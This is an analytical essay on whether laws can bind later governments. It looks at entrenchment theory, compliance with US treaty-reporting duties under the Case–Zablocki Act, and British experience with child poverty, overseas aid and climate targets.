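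Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, want to discard this rule. They imagine a statute with two parts. One bans bicycles from a park, and the other requires a two-thirds vote in both houses to lift the ban. A later majority could get around this by first repealing the two-thirds requirement by simple majority and then lifting the ban. The drafters therefore have to make the requirement protect itself as well, so that changing either part takes two-thirds. (The US Senate's rules already protect the sixty-vote requirement for ending debate in a similar way.)

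Posner and Vermeule would permit such laws mainly because they make commitments credible. Lenders might charge a government less interest if no future government could repudiate the debt by a simple majority. Members of Congress might all agree that some military bases should close, yet each expect to give in to local pressure when a base in their own district is listed, and so prefer to bind themselves beforehand. Posner and Vermeule also argue that nobody objects to a law that will expire, although it forces a later legislature to act if it wants the law to continue, and they see no good reason to object to a law that a later legislature cannot repeal by a simple majority.

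Posner and Vermeule then suppose that the legislature, instead of setting a two-thirds requirement, tears up the park's smooth paths and lays gravel. A later majority that wants cycling must pay for new paths, and may decide it can't afford them. Both laws keep bicycles out by making it harder to let them in. Since nearly every law is hard to undo, they argue, every legislature binds its successors somewhat, and it makes little sense to forbid only one method.

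Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003), in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, replied in defence of the traditional rule. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, summarise the critics' case. A later legislature usually knows more than an earlier one, so entrenchment can lock in mistakes. It also lets an extreme or badly motivated majority do damage that lasts long after voters have removed it. And it breaks the link between the law and what most people now want, a link that Julian Eule, an earlier critic, considered a basic assumption of American politics.

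Posner and Vermeule had tried to answer the point about extreme majorities by observing that a reckless Congress could already abolish the army or give the treasury away. But the fact that a legislature can already do harm is a poor reason to give it another way to do so. Their gravel example also leaves out a difference that matters for promises. A legislature that lays gravel has to buy it, while one that writes "two-thirds" into a statute spends almost nothing and leaves the whole burden to its successors. Entrenchment by supermajority therefore has the same defect as the distant target, which also leaves the burden to others.

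Gilbert (2019) writes in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* that entrenchment gives people stable law they can plan around but prevents majorities from getting what they want, and that legal scholars have made little progress in resolving this tension.

Levinson and Sachs doubt that lawyers are right to focus on special voting rules, because politicians often entrench their policies without them. Franklin Roosevelt wanted Social Security, the American public pension system, to be politically impossible to repeal, and boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it. The programme created millions of beneficiaries who would defend it. Politicians can also entrench their policies by weakening their opponents. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republicans sharply restricted public-sector unions, which mostly support Democrats, but exempted those that had endorsed the Republican governor.

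Levinson and Sachs also imagine a coalition that wants its climate policy to survive the next election. It could seek a constitutional amendment, pass an unrepealable statute, rig the election rules, or create tradeable emissions permits, whose owners would then lobby to keep the system. American lawyers regard the unrepealable statute as plainly illegitimate and barely notice the permits, although either might protect the policy from a hostile majority. Levinson and Sachs find no fully persuasive reason for treating the two differently, and end up doubting whether "entrenchment" has clear boundaries.

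### Free to change course, if it says so

A reporting duty looks harmless by comparison, because it doesn't stop a new government from changing the policy and the legislature can repeal the duty by an ordinary vote. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) observes that even opponents of entrenchment don't condemn every procedural rule that slows a later legislature, such as a requirement to hold hearings. Posner and Vermeule's definition of entrenchment excludes laws that a simple majority can repeal.

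That answer is a little too simple, as an argument over the Gramm-Rudman Act of 1985 shows. The act set limits on the federal deficit and required automatic spending cuts if Congress exceeded them. A later Congress could raise the limits by simple majority, and did so several times, so Posner and Vermeule call the act only "pseudo-entrenchment". The lawyer Paul Kahn had objected that it burdened later Congresses in practice, because a majority might be willing to exceed the limits but not to take the political blame for overriding the act.

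The case for reporting depends on this reluctance. Supporters can't tell sceptics that the duty makes a promise harder to reverse and also tell democrats that it leaves the successor just as free. The duty does put pressure on the successor, so supporters have to show that the pressure is legitimate.

Under Levinson and Sachs's working definition, something is entrenchment only if it prevents the present majority from getting its way. Suppose a new government keeps inspecting bridges because most voters would be angry to learn that it had stopped. That isn't entrenchment, because the report has helped the present majority get its way. It would be entrenchment if a small group used the report to block a change that most people want, for example through years of lawsuits over whether a document was adequate. Pressure from informed voters is much easier to defend than pressure from a small group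 with the best lawyers.

Involving courts and adding waiting periods, as sceptics propose, makes a report harder to ignore, but it also gives a determined minority more ways to obstruct an elected government. An independent reviewer seems the safest of these additions on democratic grounds, because it can contradict ministers but can't stop them from acting.

Even a report that only informs people isn't entirely neutral, because the old government chose what to count. A new minister might replace yearly bridge visits with sensors that detect cracks sooner, and would then have to report that the department had inspected no bridges. Drafters can reduce this problem by letting ministers explain their choices in the same report, and by adding a sunset clause so that a later legislature has to decide whether the information is still worth having. These changes give the successor more freedom but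 make the promise a little less secure.

### Four questions for the evidence

Supporters and critics disagree about what successors actually do, and four questions divide them.

1. **Do successors deliver the reports and leave the duty standing?** The sceptics expect late or empty reports, followed by repeal once the duty becomes inconvenient. Supporters expect most successors to find filing less trouble than repeal.

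2. **Does an admitted breach cost the successor anything?** If voters, courts and lenders shrug, the duty merely documents the reversal. If they do react, it matters whether they are punishing a bad decision or the kind of change that people voted for.

3. **Does regular certification protect a promise or invite its end?** An official who must repeatedly declare that a condition is met can't let the subject drift. But each deadline also gives a hostile successor a fresh occasion to refuse, and may force a decision on someone who would otherwise have left the promise alone.

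4. **Does any of this carry over to companies?** The democratic objection is weaker there. As Posner and Vermeule note, a company's board can sign contracts that bind later boards, and people who buy the shares afterwards pay a price that takes those contracts into account. Citizens get no such choice about the laws they inherit. A company's new managers can't repeal a reporting law either, though they can lobby against it. In many cases they can do something simpler, which is to rewrite the promise before the next report is due.

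## Do successors deliver the reports, and does the duty last?

The Case–Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the American executive branch to send Congress the agreements it reaches with foreign governments. Nine later presidents, from both parties, have inherited the duty, so there is an unusually long record of whether successors file. That record covers little beyond filing, because the act applies to the text of each new agreement and doesn't require anyone to report on whether the country is keeping the old ones.

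Under the Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Presidents usually avoid that vote by making executive agreements. *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020) reports that these have accounted for well over 90% of American international agreements since the late 1930s. A congressional subcommittee created in 1969 discovered deals on military aid and foreign bases that Congress had not known about. Lawmakers responded with the act, which required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of an agreement within sixty days of its entry into force.

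Presidents could still avoid the duty to report by making agreements that were not legally binding, such as the Obama administration's 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, because the act didn't cover them. Nobody in the executive branch kept a central record of such agreements, as *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) notes.

Congress narrowed this gap with an amendment that took effect in September 2023. The act's current text in the U.S. Code, *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*, requires monthly reports that list each agreement after it is signed and again after it takes effect. The State Department must also post most texts on its website within 120 days after they take effect. The act covers a nonbinding deal if it could significantly affect foreign policy, or if a senior member of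 either foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing. Nonbinding deals made under the legal powers of the armed forces or the intelligence agencies remain exempt. That is a large exception, since the Defense Department has identified more than 6,000 nonbinding agreements, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

### Nearly a third late

The amendment also ordered the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to check compliance every three years. The first audit, GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), covers October 2023 to March 2025, nearly sixteen months of Joe Biden's presidency and a little over two of Donald Trump's second term. The auditors listed all 311 unclassified agreements State reported under the new rules and compared the dates they were signed and took effect with the dates Congress received them. A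 report was late if it hadn't arrived by the end of the following month.

The State Department reported 90 of the 311 agreements late at one or both stages, by an average of 2.3 monthly reports. It should have reported one agreement, concluded on 4 November 2024, by the end of December, but didn't tell Congress about it until the end of March. Only 14 of the 90 late reports came in the first six months, so agencies' unfamiliarity with the new rules explains little of the lateness.

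State did worse with the website. From a random sample of 156 agreements, GAO estimated that State had posted 86% of the texts it had to publish, but only 53% of them on time. Readers had to look for each agreement and its legal basis across four web pages, and could not search the whole collection by country or subject.

Earlier figures suggest that reports have long been late. The first four rows below come from Hathaway and colleagues, who used official reports and the State Department's database. The last row comes from GAO.

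| Period | Share reported late | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 25% (132 of 520) | 60 days after entry into force |
| 1981 | 27% (99 of 368) | 60 days after entry into force |
| 1993–1999 | 13.5% | 60 days after entry into force |
| 2006–2013 | About 40% | 60 days after entry into force |
| October 2023–March 2025 | 29% (90 of 311) | End of the month after signing, and again after taking effect |

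Because the deadline changed, the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. But late reports were common under both Democratic and Republican presidents, and most of the explanations are mundane. Officials told GAO about signed copies delayed in the post, unfinished translations, staff turnover and clerical errors. The law gives other agencies fifteen days to send their agreements to State's treaty office, but the office doesn't track whether they meet that deadline. Drawing on his own time in that office, Hollis (2026) adds in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* that officials build careers by negotiating agreements but get little credit for the paperwork of reporting them.

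So the record to March 2025 shows neglect more than defiance. But neglect can still help a defiant successor, because when nearly a third of reports are late for innocent reasons, nobody can tell from one more late report that someone is hiding something.

### Agreements that never reached Congress

GAO counted only the agreements that agencies had handed over, so its figures can't show how many State never reported. Hathaway and colleagues sued under the Freedom of Information Act to find out for an earlier period. They obtained the 5,689 cover memos that State said it had sent to Congress with unclassified agreements between January 1989 and January 2017, and compared them with HeinOnline, a private legal database that State Department lawyers considered more complete than the government's own.

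HeinOnline held 2,027 agreements with no matching memo. The researchers examined a random sample of 92 and judged that perhaps half might be exempt as treaties, nonbinding documents or agreements too minor to count. That left well over a thousand that State apparently should have reported.

Some of those may have reached Congress after all. The 2014 security pact that kept nearly 10,000 American troops in Afghanistan was one of the agreements without a memo, and a government lawyer later explained that someone had misfiled the paperwork. Hathaway and colleagues conclude that either the State Department had been underreporting for decades or it had wrongly certified to a court that its records were complete. Congress would struggle to identify missing reports if the department itself can't establish which ones it sent.

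Congress's 2022 amendment gave State 270 days to create a channel for its staff to report suspected violations. In May 2026, GAO found no such channel. State also rejected as unreasonable a recommendation that it regularly ask other agencies to confirm that they had handed everything over.

### What a late report costs

The act sets no penalty for late reporting. Congress has twice tried to add one by withholding money to carry out any agreement that State had reported late, first for 1988–1989 and then for 2005–2007. It adopted the second ban after learning that State had failed to send it more than 600 agreements dating back to 1997. But as the Cato Institute points out, both bans stopped applying to an agreement as soon as State submitted the text, so an agency that missed the deadline could restore the funding by reporting late. Cato proposes making the restriction permanent and requiring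 a vote to lift it.

More often, Congress has responded to poor reporting by adding another reporting duty. In 1978 it required the president to explain each year why any agreements had arrived late. According to the explanations for 1978 and 1981, the delays were mostly due to other agencies being too slow to send State their paperwork. State gave GAO the same reason more than forty years later.

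Courts seldom enforce a duty to report to Congress alone. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Hodel* (1988), a federal appeals court declined to judge whether the Interior Department had given Congress an adequate report, reasoning that Congress was better placed to decide. But a congressional majority that supports the president may not demand a better report.

A duty to publish is different because it gives outsiders something to sue over. The Lawfare Institute, a non-profit publisher on national security, sued the State Department in March 2026 over agreements missing from the department's website. It alleged that by April 2025 the department had posted nothing from that year, and that when the suit was filed it had posted no binding agreement that took effect after June 2025. The missing texts allegedly included deals under which Costa Rica, Panama and El Salvador accepted people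 deported from the United States, and a minerals agreement with Ukraine.

In August 2026 Chief Judge James Boasberg allowed most of the case to proceed in *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State* (2026, available on Law.co). He held that a publisher deprived of information that the law makes public suffers a real injury. State had argued that it was short of staff after a major restructuring and that other agencies might not have handed over the texts. Boasberg answered that every agency has limited resources and that the act makes State alone responsible for publishing. But he treated Lawfare's factual claims as true, as judges do at this stage, and didn't order State to post anything. He also dismissed the broader claim that State had decided to stop complying altogether, because Lawfare offered too few facts to support it.

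In the model of a successor's choices, this means $W$, the penalty for withholding a report, depends partly on who is entitled to receive it. But suing over individual documents is slow. Lawfare had to name specific missing agreements, and could do so only because journalists had already reported that they existed.

### Refusing on constitutional grounds

Presidents sometimes claim a right to withhold a required report. They usually argue that disclosure would harm national security or diplomacy, expose confidential advice, or interfere with the president's control of the executive branch. They also treat requirements to propose legislation as optional, because the Constitution has the president recommend whatever measures he thinks necessary.

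These objections often appear in signing statements, which presidents issue when they sign a bill. The bill renewing the Patriot Act, an anti-terrorism law, required reports on how the government had used its surveillance powers. When George W. Bush signed it in 2006, he claimed authority "to withhold information the disclosure of which could impair foreign relations". A president can later cite such a statement as an excuse for not reporting, but it doesn't repeal the duty or prove that a president will ignore it.

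A successor who inherits a reporting duty can also inherit an excuse for not fulfilling it. The Global Magnitsky Act of 2016 lets the leaders of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee ask the president to determine whether a particular foreigner has committed serious human rights abuses, and gives the president 120 days to report back. Barack Obama signed the act but reserved the right to decline such requests. In October 2018 senators made such a request about the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The Trump administration let the deadline pass the following February without making the determination, and claimed the same discretion.

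Congress met a similar refusal over car tariffs. In December 2019 it ordered the Commerce Department to publish a report on whether imported cars threatened national security. The Justice Department advised that the president could withhold it under executive privilege, the right presidents claim to keep internal advice and sensitive information confidential. Biden's Commerce Department released the report in 2021. A new administration can therefore release reports its predecessor withheld, as well as withhold reports itself, and it may be glad to publish material that embarrasses its predecessor.

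The Supreme Court has accepted that Congress may generally require information. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), it described receiving reports as incidental to Congress's work of making laws. Disputes are usually over what a president may leave out. A successor who expects to win such a dispute, or expects nobody to raise it, has less reason to seek repeal of the reporting law.

### Ending a report by doing nothing

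Many recurring reporting duties have no end date, the Congressional Research Service notes, so they accumulate. According to Hollis, the State Department alone must produce about 500 other reports. Some are duplicates or have outlived their purpose, and officials who spend weeks on a report that nobody reads have a fair complaint.

Congress tried to end many reporting duties at once with the Federal Reports Elimination and Sunset Act of 1995. With some exceptions, the act ended the legal duty to produce the regular reports on a list that the Clerk of the House had drawn up in 1993. The duties were to end after four years, but Congress later moved the date to 15 May 2000. The act reversed the usual rule that a majority must vote to end a reporting duty. A listed duty would lapse unless a majority voted to keep it, so it could end without any legislator having to defend the decision.

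On 2 May 2000, less than two weeks before the deadline, a new law saved the yearly count of court-approved wiretaps and required it to include how often investigators encountered encryption. No such law saved the president's yearly explanation of late international agreements, which lapsed. The duty to send Congress the agreements themselves survived, presumably because it applies whenever a new agreement is made rather than on a regular schedule.

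The lapse of this requirement may not explain why late reports rose from 13.5% in the 1990s to about 40% in 2006–2013. About a quarter were late in 1978 and 1981, when the president still had to explain late reports, so the explanations can't have been enough to make State deliver on time.

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had a better-known report on the list. From 1978 it had to report to Congress twice a year on monetary policy, including the range within which it wanted the supply of money and credit to grow. The legal duty expired in May 2000. The Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, still presented a report and testified in July, but the Fed stopped setting the growth ranges, which it no longer found useful. That December Congress restored the twice-yearly report and hearing without the ranges. The report outlasted the legal duty because both the Fed and Congress wanted it,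 so the case is little evidence that a successor would deliver a report it would rather not write.

Later cuts have been narrower. A 2010 law told agencies to propose outdated reports for removal each year, and the Government Reports Elimination Act of 2014 scrapped or trimmed several dozen. Congress used an automatic deadline again for the Pentagon, ending a long list of its recurring reports at the end of 2021 unless other legislation preserved them. Such a deadline helps a successor who dislikes a report, because inaction or a few allies on the right committee is enough to prevent its renewal.

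### How often a new majority repeals

Studies of federal law suggest that a change of control makes repeal more likely. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) followed the domestic programmes that the federal government created between 1971 and 2003. They found that Congress regularly cut or ended programmes, contrary to the common belief that programmes never die. Congress was more likely to do so when the balance of parties in Congress had shifted since the programme began.

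In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found that Congress was more likely to amend major laws that had been passed under divided government. Amendment may be a greater risk to a reporting duty than repeal, because changing a few words can remove the one figure that made a report embarrassing while the report continues.

Neither study examines reporting duties separately, and these could last longer or less long than spending programmes. Ending a report saves little money, so successors have less reason to do it, but a report has fewer beneficiaries who would fight for it than, say, a farm subsidy does.

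The Case–Zablocki Act has lasted more than fifty years, and its main amendments have mostly made it stricter. Hollis suggests that one reason is that State Department lawyers resent the paperwork but value the act, because it gives them leverage to make the Defense Department and other agencies consult them about deals. A duty seems more likely to last when the officials who have to carry it out also benefit from it.

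### The targets went, and the figures stayed

British governments usually find repeal easier. The Child Poverty Act 2010 shows what can survive repeal. Labour passed the act in March 2010, weeks before losing power, with support from the other main parties. It required the government to meet four targets by 2020. The best known was to have fewer than 10% of children living in households with less than 60% of the national median income. The others covered low income measured against a fixed standard, low income combined with going without basic goods, and poverty that lasted for years. Ministers also had to publish a strategy and report on progress.

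The Conservatives won a majority in 2015 and set about removing the targets. They had a reasonable objection to the main measure, which was that when a recession lowers the median income, some families rise above the poverty line with no more money to spend. But forecasters also expected Britain to miss the target badly, and repeal would spare ministers from having to report the failure in 2020.

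The Welfare Reform and Work Act 2016 abolished all four targets and renamed the old law the Life Chances Act. It instead required ministers to report to Parliament on children in workless households and on children's school results. A family can be poor even when the parents work, so the new report could show improvement while poverty got worse.

In January 2016 the House of Lords, where the government had no majority, voted to make ministers keep reporting on children's family incomes. The Commons rejected that amendment, but the government later accepted a narrower duty to publish every year the percentage of children in poverty on each of the four old measures. Ministers no longer had to meet any poverty target, produce a strategy or explain a bad result.

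The concession required little of the government because its statisticians already produced the figures. Ministers had also insisted that publication would continue, so it was awkward for them to oppose a law requiring it. A target commits a government to spending money or admitting failure, whereas refusing to publish existing figures mainly looks like concealment.

The same 2016 act limited some benefits to a family's first two children. For years, campaigners and opposition politicians used the poverty figures to attack that limit, and in November 2025 a Labour government announced that it would abolish the limit. The figures probably helped the critics, but the legal duty was only partly responsible for that, because the statisticians might well have kept publishing the figures without it.

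### The easiest way out

On this evidence, a successor who dislikes a report will most often deliver it late rather than end the duty. In the American figures, between about one in seven and two in five reports were late, under presidents who mostly did not object to the duty. No comparable figure exists for how often whole duties end, so the rates of lateness, expiry and repeal can't be compared directly. But expiry has ended reports in batches whenever Congress set an end date and then failed to act. Targeted repeal seems to be the rarest of the three, and the British government that attempted it dropped its targets but had to keep publishing the numbers.

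Supporters of reporting duties were therefore largely right that successors would rather leave a duty in place than repeal it, though partly because ignoring a deadline has few consequences. A high $R$, the burden of repeal, does little to protect a duty while $W$ is close to zero. Drafters who worry about a hostile successor would do better to require publication on a fixed date, in a form that lets outsiders notice a missing report and challenge the failure in court, and to leave out any sunset clause that a successor could wait out.

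## When a government reports that it has missed its target: British aid and climate law

A successor can also file the report on time, admit that the promise is broken, and carry on. One British law commits the government to spending 0.7% of national income on overseas aid, and another limits the country's greenhouse gas emissions. The main parties supported both laws, and both rely on reports to Parliament. Yet Britain has missed the aid target every year since 2021 but stayed within all three emissions limits whose periods have ended.

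### A duty that came with its own excuses

The 0.7% figure is a United Nations target for aid. The *International Development (Reporting and Transparency) Act 2006* required British ministers to report to Parliament on aid every year and forecast when they would reach the target. *Breaching the 0.7% international aid target* (Fox, 2025) recounts that all three main parties promised at the 2010 election to meet the target and put it into law. Ruth Fox directs the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament.

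The National Audit Office's *Managing the Official Development Assistance target* (2017) reports that Britain first met the target in 2013. The law requiring it came two years later, so its purpose was to protect existing spending from later governments.

With the coalition government's support, Michael Moore, a backbench Liberal Democrat, introduced the bill that became the *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015*. Section 1 makes it the Secretary of State's duty to ensure that aid amounts to 0.7% of national income every year. If the annual report shows that aid fell short, section 2 requires the minister to lay a statement before Parliament explaining why. Where relevant, the statement must refer to the economy, the public finances or circumstances abroad. It must also describe "any steps" the minister has taken to ensure that Britain meets the target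 the following year, so a minister who has taken none can presumably still comply.

Section 3 makes this statement the only means of holding the minister to account, and keeps the 2010 draft's rule that missing the target does not make anything unlawful. Section 4 repealed the old duty to forecast when Britain would reach 0.7%. That duty must have seemed unnecessary once Britain had reached the target.

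Parliament had heard the objections. The International Development Committee, a group of MPs, examined a nearly identical draft in 2010 and warned that its list of acceptable reasons for a miss would give ministers "an easy excuse". The committee wanted ministers to publish an action plan after any miss, but the final act didn't require one. At the committee stage of Moore's bill in the Commons, MPs dealt with sections 2 and 3 together in five minutes. In the Lords, Lord Forsyth said the bill created only a duty to tell Parliament about a miss and give a reason.

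### Missing the target on purpose

In November 2020, with the pandemic straining the public finances, the Conservative government announced that it would cut aid to 0.5% as "a temporary measure". The chancellor, Rishi Sunak, and the foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, said at first that the government would look at changing the law, because they couldn't predict when the finances would recover. By March 2021 ministers had dropped the idea, arguing that the economic emergency justified missing the target without changing the law.

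Lord Garnier, a former solicitor general, objected that the act allowed for an unintended miss but not a planned one. Until Parliament changed the law, he wrote, the government "cannot deliberately aim off or fire blanks". In June, Andrew Mitchell, a former Conservative development secretary, tried to restore aid spending to 0.7% by amending an unrelated bill. The Speaker ruled his amendment out of order but told the government to find a way for the Commons to decide the matter.

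In July 2021 Sunak set two conditions for returning to 0.7%. Official forecasts had to show that the government wasn't borrowing for day-to-day spending and that underlying debt was falling, both "on a sustainable basis", a phrase he didn't define. MPs approved these tests the next day by 35 votes, in a motion with no legal force. The House of Lords, which had helped pass the act, had no vote on the motion.

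Lord Judge, a former head of the judiciary in England and Wales, asked whether a minister's statement could suspend a duty that Parliament had imposed by statute. Fox concludes that in effect it could, as long as enough MPs allowed it. In her view, ministers are back in the position they were in under the 2006 act, when they had to forecast when they would meet the target but did not have to meet it. Unlike in 2006, they do not owe Parliament a forecast.

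In law, the duty has stayed in force, and every year below 0.7% has been a breach that a minister must explain. But section 3 keeps the dispute out of the courts, so no judge could decide between Garnier and the government. Only MPs had any power over the matter, and most of them belonged to the governing party. The act did not provide for a vote, but MPs got one because the Speaker insisted.

The duty's timing weakened it further. The annual report covers a year that has already ended, so ministers explain a cut long after they have decided on it and the money has gone elsewhere.

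### From a temporary cut to a "new normal"

Labour won the 2024 election promising to restore aid to 0.7% of national income "as soon as fiscal circumstances allow". In February 2025 the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a cut to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for defence. The Straits Times' *British government under fire for ‘wrecking ball’ aid cuts* notes that his development minister resigned. Fox saw no sign that ministers would hold another vote like the one in 2021, though their majority was large enough to win it safely.

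Ministers have been open about the reason for the cut. In March 2026 the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, told MPs that it was "not an ideological step" but a hard choice forced by threats to national security, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary statement on International Development*. A year earlier the aid minister, Jenny Chapman, had spoken of a "new normal", according to Prospect's *foreign aid in numbers*.

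Aid fell from 0.5% of national income in 2024 to 0.44% in 2025, a drop of £987 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *UK Cuts Aid To Poorest Nations By £118 Million*. Much larger cuts are planned. *UK aid spending to 2029*, by the Independent Commission for Aid Impact, the official aid watchdog, reports that aid peaked at £15.3 billion in 2023 and is due to fall to £8.8 billion in 2027–28, a cut of 42%. These figures include the cost of supporting refugees during their first year in Britain. Without that cost, planned aid for 2027–28 is only 0.237% of national income.

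Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and inherited both the legal target and the plan to miss it. The Foreign Office had published the detailed cuts in its annual report a few days earlier, on the last day before MPs left for the summer. Devpolicy Blog's *Little Britain or Great Britain?* (2026) describes hopes that Burnham would reverse some of the cuts, because he had made Ed Miliband, a strong supporter of aid, foreign secretary.

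By late November he had announced no date for a return to 0.7%. The Foreign Office minister Kirsty McNeill repeated in a written answer on UK Parliament's *Development Aid* (2026) page that it would happen "when the fiscal circumstances allow". Ten days later, in another answer under the same title, she explained that ministers had fixed aid budgets in cash and would not adjust them automatically if national income changed. Aid might therefore be above or below 0.3%. According to the Center for Global Development's *Will the UK Miss Its Much-Reduced Aid Target?*, the government was on course to fall £412 million short of even 0.3% in 2027.

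The law still has some influence on what ministers say, but less on what officials do. Ministers still call the cut temporary and name 0.7% as the goal, although ICAI found no evidence in the spending plans of preparations to return to it. According to ICAI, the Foreign Office used to raise or lower its spending late each year so that total aid exactly met the target. It continued to do this after the cut, but aimed for the Treasury's figure of 0.5% instead of the 0.7% in the statute.

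### How the Climate Change Act works

The aid act requires an explanation after the target is missed. Most duties in the Climate Change Act 2008 fall due earlier, while ministers can still try to meet the target. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025) explains the main steps.

1. **A distant target.** The government must ensure that net emissions in 2050 are at least 100% below their 1990 level, or net zero.
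2. **Five-year budgets.** Ministers set a limit on total emissions for each five-year period, twelve years ahead. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts, recommends the level. Ministers decide on it, and both Houses vote.
3. **A plan.** Ministers must then prepare policies capable of meeting the budget and lay them before Parliament.
4. **A yearly review.** The committee reports to Parliament every year on progress.
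5. **A reply.** Ministers must respond to the committee, but they don't have to take its advice.
6. **A final account.** After each period, ministers report the total. If it is over the limit, they must explain why and say how later cuts will make up for the excess.

The aid act doesn't require a later government to make up a shortfall from an earlier year, but the climate act requires a later government to deal with excess emissions. No British government has yet had to do so. According to final figures in the Climate Change Committee's *2024 Progress Report to Parliament* (2024), the country met its third budget, for 2018–2022, as it had the first two.

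In September 2023 Sunak, by then prime minister, relaxed several climate policies and argued that this would save families money. The committee's next annual report, published two weeks after the Conservatives lost office, found no evidence for that claim. It was particularly critical of his decision to exempt a fifth of households from a planned ban on new fossil-fuel boilers. It also found that credible plans covered only about a third of the cuts needed for Britain's 2030 commitment under the Paris agreement, up from a quarter a year before. The poor assessment in the previous year's report hadn't stopped Sunak from relaxing the policies.

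Some of the act's influence may be less visible. For *The impact of strategic climate legislation*, Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021) interviewed people inside and outside government who had worked with the act. The interviewees broadly credited it with giving climate policy a more predictable routine and improving political debate. But people who have spent years on a law may well overrate it, and interviews can't establish what emissions would have been without it.

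### An order to write a better plan

The third step gave campaigners grounds to sue because, as Reid had noted, judges enforce a duty to write a plan more readily than a national target. A government can't prove in 2022 that it will meet a limit for the 2030s, but a court can check whether its plan satisfies the act.

The plan was the Net Zero Strategy of October 2021, which covered the sixth carbon budget, for 2033–2037. Friends of the Earth and two other groups challenged it, and in July 2022 the High Court ruled it unlawful. Officials had calculated that the policies whose effects they could measure would deliver about 95% of the cuts required. The minister had approved the strategy without knowing how much each policy would contribute or how the government would make up the rest, and Parliament hadn't received those details either. The court ordered ministers to send Parliament a fuller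 analysis by the end of March 2023 (Dunne, 2024, *How should Parliament handle the Seventh Carbon Budget*). Philip Dunne was then the Conservative chair of the Commons committee on the environment.

Ministers met the deadline with a revised plan, but in May 2024 the High Court ruled that it was also unlawful. The main fault this time was that the minister had assumed the policies would deliver in full, without enough information about how likely that was. The court gave the government until May 2025 to try again, and later extended this to October because of the 2024 election.

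Neither ruling told ministers which policies to adopt, so the judges avoided the kind of decision about public spending that the Court of Appeal had refused to make over fuel poverty. But under the rulings, a minister who lays a climate plan that won't meet the carbon budget has broken the law again, even if the minister is honest about the shortfall, whereas one who honestly reports that aid has fallen short has done everything the aid act can enforce.

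The second order also outlasted the government that lost the case. Labour took office two months after the ruling and had to produce the new plan, which it published at the end of October 2025. This is a weak test of whether the law can bind a successor, since Labour wanted a stronger climate policy anyway.

The threat of a lawsuit may matter more often than a lawsuit does. The Conversation cites a review of the act which found that civil servants were "petrified" of judicial review, in which courts check whether ministers have acted lawfully. Officials used the act to remind ministers that policies they disliked were a legal requirement. But this power is limited. Sunak relaxed his policies between the two rulings, and neither order required anyone to restore them.

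### Scotland changes the law

Until 2024, Scotland's own climate legislation set yearly targets as well as the 75% cut by 2030 that Sturgeon's government had promised. In March 2024 the Climate Change Committee, which also advises the Scottish government, reported that the 2030 target was no longer credible. Scottish ministers announced the following month that they would drop it. In November the Scottish Parliament replaced the yearly and 2030 targets with five-year carbon budgets, but kept the 2045 date for net zero.

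The Conversation called the decision "the most brazen violation of a statutory climate target yet". That seems harsh compared with the aid cuts. Scottish ministers asked their parliament to change the law before the target date arrived, whereas five British prime ministers in a row have left the 0.7% duty in law while spending less than it requires.

The Scottish government also had less choice than ministers in London had over aid, because changing the 2030 target was probably its only lawful option. If it had kept the target, it would have had to give the Scottish Parliament a plan for meeting it, just after its own advisers had reported that this was no longer realistic. Such a plan would have been easy to challenge in court.

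The committee's report helped ministers make the change. Its expert finding that the target was out of reach made the change look realistic, although it was partly the result of years of slow progress under the same party. An independent reviewer can therefore make a promise easier or harder to drop, depending on when it reports and how far behind the government already is.

### Which difference matters

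The three cases make it possible to check several explanations for why the aid promise failed and Britain's climate targets have so far survived.

| | Aid | British climate targets | Scotland's 2030 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewer | Yes, mainly for value for money | Yes, for progress towards the target | Yes, the same committee |
| Length of each target period | One year | Five years | One year |
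| Support when passed | All main parties | All main parties | Broad |
| Duty to have a plan that meets the target | No | Yes, and courts have enforced it | Yes |
| What ministers did | Missed the target and left the law alone | Relaxed some policies and had to rewrite the plan | Changed the law |

Aid also has an independent reviewer, so having one can't be the whole explanation. The 2015 act requires an independent evaluation of whether aid gives value for money, and ICAI has written plainly about the retreat from 0.7%. Its job differs from the climate committee's in a way that probably matters, since the act doesn't require ICAI to judge whether ministers have a plan for returning to the target, or require ministers to respond if they have none.

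Longer budgets seem to help. A cold winter or a recession can push a single year's figure off course, but over five years these effects partly cancel out. Missing the aid target also frees money immediately. The cut to 0.3% frees about £6 billion in 2027 alone, according to estimates quoted in Prospect, and the chancellor can spend it on defence that year. A minister who abandons a carbon budget for the late 2030s gains less in the short term.

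But the climate targets that governments have met so far may also have been easier than the ones to come. More than half of the cuts in the first three budget periods came from energy supply, mainly because power companies replaced coal with renewables. The Climate Change Committee expects more than three-quarters of the cuts in the next three periods to come from elsewhere, including cars, home heating and farming.

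The laws' popularity when they passed explains little, because both had broad support. MPs voted overwhelmingly for the climate act in 2008, with only five Conservatives against, and all three main parties backed the aid target in 2010. Perhaps as a result, neither law got much scrutiny at the stages that mattered. Dunne notes that MPs debated the sixth carbon budget for only 17 minutes, in a small committee, and saw the plan for meeting it only after they had approved it. He persuaded Sunak's government to show MPs a draft plan before the next vote, but the law didn't change, so a later government could drop that promise too.

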